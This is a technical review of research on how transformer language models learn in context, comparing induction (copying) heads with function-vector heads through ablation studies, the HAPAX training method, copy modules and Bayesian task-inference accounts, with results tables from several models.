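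Although this result is clear, it doesn't identify which heads do the copying. Three of the five were in the first layer, where there is no earlier head's output to read, so they can't be ordinary induction heads. They may supply something that copying depends on, or something the model needs for almost every task. Disabling them also affected addition problems, and in a larger test the extra effect on copying was no greater than disabling random heads could produce.

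Huang measured probabilities because disabling heads can harm a model without lowering its accuracy. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition problems. An accuracy of zero can't fall, and a model can become much less confident in the right word while still ranking it first. A program can also fail to isolate the head it is meant to disable. Each layer mixes its heads' outputs before adding them to the running vector, so setting numbers to zero after the mixing removes part of every head's output. Huang found this mistake in existing code, and the five heads that code ranked highest included none of the correct five.

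Ablating copying heads shows only whether a model uses them at one checkpoint. Repeating the ablation throughout training shows how the model's reliance on them changes, but researchers have to prevent copying during training to find out whether few-shot ability can develop without it.

### Does disabling the heads stop copying?

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on their small models at different stages of training. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference, from when it first jumped until the end of training.

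Olsson and colleagues considered these ablations their strongest evidence, but they apply mainly to attention-only models. Most transformers also have a feed-forward block in each layer, a small network that processes one position at a time. Heads and blocks can produce an effect together, so the damage from removing a head no longer measures that head's own contribution. Removing a head can also understate its importance if another head does the same job. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale language models or measure few-shot accuracy after any ablation.

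Induction heads also matter for patterns that literal copying can't handle. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a", in which the token after "c" depends on the block. When they zero-ablated all the induction heads in Qwen2.5 models, the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion version became much worse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

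They then disabled one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the ones from the right kind of block. Some induction heads can therefore use the wider context to decide which earlier continuation to copy, which is closer to what few-shot classification requires.

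Disabling only one or a few heads often has a much smaller effect. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zero-ablated the top induction head in each of eight small open models and, separately, the feed-forward block in the same layer. The table shows how much a copying score worsened after each ablation in five of the models. The last column shows how many standard deviations the head's effect was above the average for 24 random heads.

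| Model | Head disabled | Feed-forward block disabled | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

In five of the eight models, disabling the block did more damage than disabling the head. A feed-forward block can't copy by itself because it doesn't move information between positions, but later heads and the final prediction may depend on its output. The comparison is also uneven, since a block is a much larger part of the model than one head. In Pythia-70M, disabling the top head had a large effect, but not clearly larger than disabling random heads.

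*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the top five induction heads in several models. This removed up to 63.7% of the improvement that models normally show on repeated text, but only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Other heads seem to compensate in the GPT-2 models, so the small effects there don't mean that these models copy without induction heads. In Pythia-410M, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that disabling six heads cut accuracy on a copying test by 43%, and disabling all 11 heads that passed its screen for induction cut it to zero. Accuracy was only 3.7% before any heads were disabled, so this test had little room to show differences.

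### Few-shot accuracy falls too

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they disabled random heads from the same layers.

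Some of their tasks used arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" for patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the model had to tell strings like "XHXH" from random letters. In another, it had to tell a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") from a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier"). A harder version had four kinds of pair and four labels. The accuracies for Llama-3-8B, with 10 examples for two labels and 20 for four, were:

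| Task | Full model | Top 1% disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Chance accuracy is 50% with two labels. On the letter strings, about ten heads accounted for most of what the model gained from the examples. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, where disabling the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the same task from 88.1% to 73.4%, and disabling random heads reduced it to 86.9%. Every label follows a colon, so literal copying can't explain these results, and the disabled heads must have done something more selective.

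Crosbie and Shutova left the copying heads in place and blocked only the attention that copying would use. The final colon, for example, could no longer attend to the earlier labels. With 1% of heads blocked in this way, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on the letter strings, not far above the 59.7% it scored with those heads disabled. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually lowered accuracy more than disabling did, possibly because a blocked head attends to irrelevant tokens and passes misleading information to later layers.

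Crosbie and Shutova took this as evidence that the heads work by induction. But blocking would also remove the input of a head that uses the labels to identify the task, so the result doesn't show whether the heads copy labels or use them in some other way.

The team also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When they disabled the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B, this improvement shrank by 63.8% on judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% when they disabled random heads. On sentiment classification it shrank by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate speech detection was the only task on which disabling induction heads in Llama-3-8B did not hurt considerably more than disabling random ones. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy by around 20%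 on the three tasks the full model could do.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores clearly contributed to few-shot accuracy in both models. It is less clear whether they did so by copying, because a head that scores well on random tokens may have another function. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that disabling one mechanism can't show that it is the only one.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

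Todd and colleagues devised the function-vector score to find heads that carry information about the task. Let ā(t) be a head's average output at the final position of correctly labelled prompts for a task t, such as giving the opposite of a word. The score measures how much this average helps the model on a prompt with shuffled labels:

score = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā(t)) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

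If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the score is 0.15. The score was averaged over many prompts and tasks. Since ā(t) is an average over prompts with different questions, it can't contain the answer to any particular question. It mainly reflects what the prompts have in common, which includes the task.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten highest-scoring of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

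v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the selected heads

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers had a large effect:

| Model | Shuffled labels | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly with ten normal examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

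A prompt without examples contains no answer to copy, so the vector must work by some means other than copying. It doesn't seem to contain a finished answer either, because it had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. The layers in between apparently use it to start a computation the model has already learned.

At the end of a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mostly to the labels in the examples, as induction heads do. But on other text with repeated tokens, some function-vector heads don't show the induction pattern.

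### Removing one kind of head while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to identify the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them. For each kind of head, they mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring.

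In the first experiment, removing the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing the top induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads, which agrees with what Crosbie and Shutova found.

The two groups are related, however. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by only 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. An experimenter who removes many induction heads will therefore also remove function-vector heads.

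Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations of each kind of head but spared the top 2% of the other kind. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, the induction-head ablation skipped about 20 function-vector heads and removed the next-ranked induction heads instead. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did much more harm. The results were similar when they set a head's output to zero or replaced it with the output of another random head.

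Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, so a few remaining copying heads are less likely to have compensated here than in the experiments on one or five heads. The result is good evidence that these larger models can do the tested tasks without most of their specialized copying heads.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it, so it is unsurprising that heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks also matter for others.

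The choice of tasks may also matter. Yin and Steinhardt mostly used tasks with a meaningful rule that the model could have learned in training. The model can get Crosbie and Shutova's arbitrary labels only from the prompt, so copying may be more useful there. Overlap between the two kinds of head could account for much of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova saw, but they didn't separate the two, so their results can't show how much of it the overlap explains.

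The exception was the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Its function-vector scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small to develop function-vector heads. It also has only 48 heads, so sparing the top 2% means sparing a single head, which does little to separate the two kinds. Still, many experiments on how copying develops use models of about this size or smaller, and their results may lead readers to overestimate how much large models rely on copying.

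Function-vector scores alone don't explain why the gap grows with model size, because they didn't rise steadily with size and were also very low in Llama 2. These ablations also can't rule out that copying played a role earlier in training, since many function-vector heads had high induction scores at earlier checkpoints.

### Why the token-loss difference gives another answer

In all but the smaller models, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* helps explain why. The researchers repeated the ablations in their standard, grown and looped 3-billion-parameter models and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens.

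With 9% of the heads disabled, removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads did more and more damage further into the text, where there is more to copy. In the token-loss difference, equal damage at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Heads removed | Added loss at token 50 | Added loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
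|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.3 nats | 0.3 nats | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.1 nats | 0.2 nats | −0.1 nats |

Here, removing function-vector heads does more damage at both positions, yet by this measure only the induction heads appear to matter. Similarly, in the standard model, function-vector heads remained more important for predicting later tokens, but removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.

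In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. When the researchers disabled larger shares of induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot scores also fell more in these models than in the standard model. For the grown model, this is consistent with its early induction heads having been duplicated.

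Removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing copying heads in all three models. But the standard and grown models had the same final size and training data, so the importance of copying heads can depend on how a model gets its layers as well as on its size.

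## What happens when training does not reward copying?

A language model that gets no reward for copying still learns to translate words, form past tenses and name capital cities from a few examples, and it does so at about the usual point in training. But it does much worse than a normally trained model at few-shot classification. Either classification depends on copying labels, or this kind of training teaches the model to avoid labels it has already seen.

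Şahin and colleagues first described their HAPAX experiment in 2025, in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. The method is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It changes what a model learns during training, whereas ablation disables heads after the model has learned to use them.

More direct methods of preventing copying had failed. Penalizing the attention pattern of induction heads did not stop models from copying. The researchers also tried replacing a head's weights with random ones whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models kept relearning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. HAPAX therefore removes the benefit of copying instead of changing the heads directly.

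### Which predictions stop counting

HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has already followed the same previous token in the context window. Writing x(j) for the token at position j, the rule masks position j if, for some earlier position i,

x(i − 1) = x(j − 1) and x(i) = x(j)

The loss is then the average of −ln p over the positions that remain. Take the sentence "The old mill burned because the old mill was dry", with each word as one token and capitals ignored. Nothing repeats in the first five words. The rule treats the other five like this:

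| Word | Previous word | What followed the previous word earlier | Does the prediction count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | because | nothing | yes |
| old | the | old | **no** |
| mill | old | mill | **no** |
| was | mill | burned | yes |
| dry | was | nothing | yes |

The model still reads the second "old mill" and can use it to predict later words, but training no longer rewards it for predicting those two words. Training still rewards it for predicting the second "the" because copying could not have predicted that word.

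At "was", copying would predict "burned", which is wrong. Wherever a prediction counts toward the loss, any token that followed the previous token earlier in the text is the wrong answer. HAPAX therefore stops rewarding copying and also rewards the model for making earlier continuations less likely, which matters for interpreting the few-shot results.

The main comparison is between two models with a billion parameters and the same random starting weights. Both were trained on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile over 19,900 steps, using the Pythia training settings. For the HAPAX model, the rule masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%.

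### Some copying remains

HAPAX weakened copying but did not remove it. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Its accuracy on repeated passages of English also fell as training went on.

The HAPAX model also did worse on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. Its accuracy at outputting the first of five listed words was 17.1%, against 95.6% for the normal model. Its accuracy at picking out a person's name in a sentence was 19.9%, against 72.0% for the normal model. Among the extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference, the HAPAX model did better on only one, finding the abstract concept in a list of five words.

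In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point. Their scores rose sharply early in training and then declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever passed 80%, and its prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Most of the top-scoring heads in the HAPAX model also lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, so they were not working as induction heads.

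Some heads matched prefixes even though training never rewarded it. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads are useful for other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can respond to their output without being trained to. To test this, they took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model, and two of them were among the top three in the final HAPAX model. Random starting weights seem to give some heads a slight tendency towards prefix matching.

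### Few-shot ability without the reward

The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. They used the standard test and a version that excluded the correct answer from the examples.

| Type of task | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, capitals and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
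| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| **All 34 tasks** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

The HAPAX model's small deficit in the standard test comes entirely from the three sentence-level tasks. Without them, it averages about 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the normal model.

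The best evidence comes from tasks with many possible answers. The HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the normal model, and the right capital city 42.3% of the time, against 29.6%. Learning not to repeat earlier answers could have helped a little. If Athens had already appeared as an answer, the model would avoid giving it as the capital of Egypt, but it would still have to choose "Cairo" from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Accuracy on most tasks was also higher with five examples than with one, so the model was learning something from the prompt.

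The copying that remained might still have been enough to support these abilities, so the researchers trained a stricter version that also masks near-repetitions. The original rule treated "National" with and without a space before it as different tokens, so the model could still learn to copy from one to the other. The stricter rule treats two tokens as the same if the vectors that represent them are similar enough. It masked 52.5% of the training tokens, and final accuracy on repeated random sequences was 89% below the normal model's.

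This version averaged 10.9% in the standard test, about half the normal model's score, and 12.8% with the target excluded. Its past-tense accuracy fell to 38.9%. But it gave the right capital city 29.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the normal model. The researchers take this as a sign that too little training was not the only reason it copied so badly. It was also the best of the three at translation, with 7.9%.

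Translation improved while other tasks got worse, which suggests that few-shot ability does not depend on copying in general. The researchers think translation improved because the rule masks many similar words within one language but few across languages, so more of the remaining training signal came from links between languages. They treat the stricter version as a stress test because the rule also removes much useful training unrelated to copying. The drop on other tasks could come from that loss or from the loss of copying.

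In 2025, Şahin and colleagues concluded that copying is not essential for learning abstractive tasks. In the 2026 EMNLP version, they claim only that the two abilities develop less closely together than researchers had supposed. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because no model in the experiment completely lost the ability to copy.

Results were clearer for a larger pair of models, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 52.4 billion tokens. In the standard test, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% and the normal model 23.0%. With the target excluded, the HAPAX model averaged 30.3% and the normal model 18.4%, and the HAPAX model was ahead on all 29 tasks with a significant difference.

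### Few-shot ability appears at the usual time

If few-shot ability grew out of copying, suppressing copying should delay it. The researchers checked this with two more pairs of billion-parameter models, each with different random starting weights. In both pairs, the normal and HAPAX models' average target-excluded scores stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time. The normal models had already learned to copy by then, since their token-loss difference peaked at around step 1,600.

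These runs lasted 18,000 steps and used different hardware and number formats from the main run, so they are not exact repeats, but the pattern was the same. Eight heads in one normal model and nine in the other passed a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models.

Excluding the target from the test can also change when few-shot ability appears to emerge. Averaged over training in the main run, scores on the two tests differed by 4.7 percentage points for the normal model but only 0.8 points for the HAPAX model. The normal model gains more from labels it can copy, so a standard test can show progress as soon as a model starts copying. This may partly explain why few-shot accuracy and copying seemed to appear together in earlier studies such as Yin and Steinhardt's, although those studies used different tasks.

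The token-loss difference jumped to 0.45 nats in the two extra normal models and then settled at about 0.42. But in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so by this measure they got worse at using context just before their few-shot ability appeared. This is probably because a text contains more repeated phrases by its 500th token than by its 50th, and the HAPAX models are bad at predicting these repeats.

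Şahin and colleagues then measured the token-loss difference only where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The sudden jump disappeared from the normal model's curve, and both models improved gradually, with no significant difference between them. The jump that first drew attention to induction heads therefore mostly reflects how well a model predicts repeated text, and is weak evidence of when the model learns to use context in other ways.

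Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX models. Disabling them reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found in normally trained models. Function-vector heads can therefore form without first being strong copying heads, even if many are in normal training.

Previous-token heads may be more important than copying itself. In the normal model, disabling the top two reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the HAPAX models, accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers disabled more of these heads. Copying and few-shot ability could therefore both use the record of which token came before, which would help explain why normal training produces them at similar times.

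### Why classification is different

The three sentence-level tasks show a different pattern from the rest. They are film-review sentiment, the topic of a news story (AG News), and multiple-choice questions answered with a letter (CommonsenseQA). These are the scores of the billion-parameter models:

| Task | Possible labels | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
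|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topics | 4 | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Multiple choice | 5 | 20.4% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% |

The normal model did far better in the standard few-shot classification test, but nearly all of its advantage disappeared when it could not copy the right label. This could mean that few-shot classification needs copying.

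But the normal model was hardly classifying. If the labels are equally common, copying the label of a random example gets 50% of the film reviews right, 25% of the news stories and 20% of the questions, for an average of 32%. The normal model averaged 39.2%, so most of its score could have come from answering with any label from the prompt. The HAPAX model averaged 9.4%, far below random copying, so it must often have answered with something other than the labels in the examples. Its low score therefore doesn't show whether it could tell a good review from a bad one.

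The same pattern appears in tasks that have only a few possible answers but don't involve whole sentences. In a task that asks which instrument a musician plays, with four possible answers, the normal model scored 23.9% in the standard test and zero with the target excluded. The HAPAX model scored 1.4% and 3.5% in the same two tests. The pattern seems to depend on how often the answer is already in the examples, not on the length of the text.

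### Avoiding labels instead of classifying

The HAPAX rule could produce these results without affecting the model's ability to classify. In a film-review prompt, every label follows an arrow. During HAPAX training, a token that had followed an earlier arrow was never the right answer at a position that counted toward the loss. A model that has learned this will avoid labels that have already appeared in the prompt, which lowers its standard score and raises its target-excluded score, however well it can classify reviews. Şahin and colleagues recognize that HAPAX discourages repetition, but this explanation of the classification scores is inferred from the rule and is not one of their findings.

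A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Imagine a model that knows which labels are possible but nothing else about the task. In the target-excluded test, it picks at random from the labels that no example has used. For the multiple-choice questions, five examples will use about three of the four wrong letters on average, which leaves the right letter and one other. If the labels are equally common, this model gets 59% of the questions right. The table compares it with the 2.8-billion-parameter models:

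| Task, target excluded | Normal | HAPAX | Model that only avoids used labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| News topics | 3.4% | 35.9% | 81% |
| Multiple choice | 14.0% | 44.3% | 59% |

The HAPAX model scores 86.7% on film reviews, three times its standard score of 28.8%, but it could score that high through avoidance alone, without classifying the reviews. The same is true of the other two tasks. Some of the answers may still reflect real classification, since no real model avoids labels perfectly, but we can't tell from the scores how many.

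Target exclusion is a fair test for translation, but when there are only a few possible labels, it is a poor way to compare a model that favours repetition with one that avoids it.

A fairer test would use each label equally often in the examples and compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A tendency to avoid earlier labels would then lower all of them by similar amounts, and any remaining difference would have to come from the review itself. Researchers could also mask every position whose previous token has appeared before, so that training neither rewards nor discourages copying. However, in the web text that Aoyama and colleagues measured, this would remove roughly half the predictions in a context of 2,048 tokens, including most of those that follow common words such as "the".

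The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to produce new answers, such as translations and capital cities, even when training gives little reward for copying and they are much worse at it. For classification, it shows that much of a small model's standard score comes from reusing labels, but not whether a model could learn to classify without copying.

### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz took the opposite approach, giving models of three sizes extra practice at copying by adding short synthetic texts to their training data. Each synthetic text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, repeated once. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of being preceded by a synthetic one, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. The comparison models were trained only on natural text, with the same amount of computation.

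The extra copying practice made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks, although it should have helped if better copying led to better few-shot learning. At a billion parameters, the best model trained with synthetic texts averaged 24.3% and the natural-text model 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at the largest.

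However, the smaller models are a better test of the idea than the largest ones. At the largest size, the synthetic texts failed to strengthen copying, since the natural-text model had higher induction scores and developed them in earlier layers. In the smaller models, the synthetic texts did make induction heads appear in earlier layers, but few-shot accuracy still did not improve.

Ablation gave another reason not to assume that strong copying heads are useful. Sabry and Belz disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the billion-parameter models. Accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with synthetic copies. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on synthetic copies creates spare copying heads that can replace each other. In the smallest models, the drops were further apart, at 22.6% for natural text and 4.9%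 with synthetic copies. But disabling random heads in the smallest natural-text model *raised* accuracy by 17%, so those results are very noisy.

The synthetic texts also replaced natural ones. At a billion parameters, perplexity on natural text was 14.9 with the synthetic texts and 14.1 without them. Having less natural text to learn from may have offset any benefit from better copying.

*From Copying to Composition* found that synthetic documents can improve few-shot ability when they train the required skill, such as combining rules. Random repeated tokens mostly train literal copying, which the model would have learned from ordinary text anyway.

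### Moving copying into a separate module

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, made copying easier by changing the architecture. Alongside the usual prediction over the whole vocabulary, their models have a small module that can point to an earlier position in the text and output the token there. The models mix the two predictions:

p(token) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(token) + λ · p_copy(token)

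where λ = c · (1 − s). The model sets c according to how useful copying seems, and s according to how likely it is that nothing in the text is worth copying. For p_copy, the module spreads its attention over the earlier positions and adds up the weights of those that contain the same token.

After the nonsense string "vek dolm tri sashu obb vek dolm tri" from the opening section, the ordinary prediction might give "sashu" a probability of 0.01 and the copying module 0.9. If c is 0.8 and s is 0.25, then λ is 0.6, and the final probability is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, so the model has to learn for itself when and what to copy.

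In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the module improved copying and reduced the number of induction heads. On a test of 64 random tokens repeated once, models with the module had four heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. With full attention, the model with the module also copied much longer sequences almost perfectly. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model did worse than assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies when another part of the network can also copy.

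The module also improved few-shot classification. On TREC, which involves sorting questions by answer type, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 55.0% in the full-attention model. It rose by 29.0 points in a model whose attention reached back only 256 tokens, and by 24.5 points in one that combined both kinds of attention. Godey and Artzi point out that a model can copy TREC's answer labels from the examples. This fits the HAPAX results, in which models not rewarded for copying did worse on the same kind of task.

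However, the module also affects how the rest of the network is trained. In an ordinary model, the training signal has to pass from a very large vocabulary through a much smaller running vector, and most of it is lost. The module gives the signal a second route. When Godey and Artzi stopped the signal from reaching the rest of the network this way, most of the module's benefit disappeared. Models with the module also made better predictions for tokens they did not copy. The improvement on TREC could therefore come partly from a better-trained network.

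The effect on classification was also less consistent after the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two models with limited or mixed attention kept large gains on TREC, but the full-attention model scored 8.0%, compared with 15.5% for its ordinary counterpart. Because the examples in TREC can contain the right label, even the clearest gains could mean either that the module made the models better at matching questions to categories or that it just made them more likely to repeat a label.

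## Can learned priors support classification without copying?

The HAPAX models, trained without a reward for copying, did badly at few-shot classification, but they may have been avoiding labels that had already appeared. So it is still possible that classification doesn't need copying. A model trained on thousands of reviews already associates "badly lit" with complaints and complaints with the word "negative". The examples may only have to indicate which known task and which set of labels apply, and the model can then choose the label using associations stored in its weights. Such a model could answer "negative" even if every example were labeled "positive".

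### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this hypothesis a mathematical form. They assume that each training document follows a hidden concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". For a list of separate tasks t, the prediction is

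p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | t, new input) · p(t | prompt)

where p(t | prompt) is proportional to p(t) · p(examples | t). The first factor, p(t), is how likely the task was before the model saw the prompt. The second is how well the task accounts for the examples.

Suppose a model knows two ways of labelling film reviews. One is by opinion ("positive" or "negative"), and the other is by topic ("acting", "music" and so on). It starts with a 20% belief in the opinion task. In that task, the right label has a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05. In the topic task, "positive" and "negative" each have a probability of 0.001. The model then has to label "Badly lit and worse acted":

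| Examples in the prompt | Belief in the opinion task | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| One, with the right label | 99.6% | 95% |
| One, with the wrong label | 93% | 88% |
| Two, both with the wrong label | 99.8% | 95% |

A wrong label is still strong evidence for the opinion task, because the topic task would almost never produce that word. The result also doesn't depend on whether "negative" appears in the examples.

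Xie and colleagues proved that a model which fits its training data perfectly will make the best possible predictions once it has enough examples. One condition is that training included the concept. Another is that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. (In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi".)

They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers reached accuracies of 60%, 81% and 85%. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples did not help. A 4-layer transformer failed on prompts from five new concepts. A model that relied on copying should have done better on the new concepts, because copying doesn't depend on having seen a concept before.

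LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention, reached 96% on the same test. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks never learned to take new labels for new characters from the prompt. So models seem able to choose among known tasks without attention heads, but learning new labels is much harder without them. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because Xie and colleagues generated their text with a process that resembles how LSTMs work.

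### What random labels do to accuracy

The best-known early evidence for the hypothesis came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random labels from the same label set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

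When a task has two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct by chance, so the researchers also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from correct examples. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than without examples.

Other changes to the examples did more damage:

| Change | Effect on the score |
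|---|---|
| Random English words instead of random labels from the right set | 5 to 16 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences instead of real inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most cases |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About the same as no examples, or worse |

The first row isolates the benefit of seeing the label set. Neither kind of prompt contains useful input-label pairings, but only one shows which answers the task allows. This result applies when the model predicts a label from an input. Min and colleagues also scored each label by how probable it made the input. Using random English words as labels then made little difference, presumably because the model no longer had to produce a label.

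These results fit the two-step hypothesis well, but some large effects don't show up in the averages. On sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. With ordinary scoring, several of the models also did hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even when the labels were correct, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Later models have been more sensitive to incorrect labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 of the same datasets. Accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples lowered accuracy. These models evidently used the pairing of inputs with labels, although they were smaller than most of those tested in 2022.

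### Larger models learn new labels

Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols on 16 classification datasets. They used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even with eight randomly labeled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing and the smallest OPT model about 5. In small models, correct labels gave barely higher accuracy than random ones, but the gap widened in larger models because accuracy with correct labels improved.

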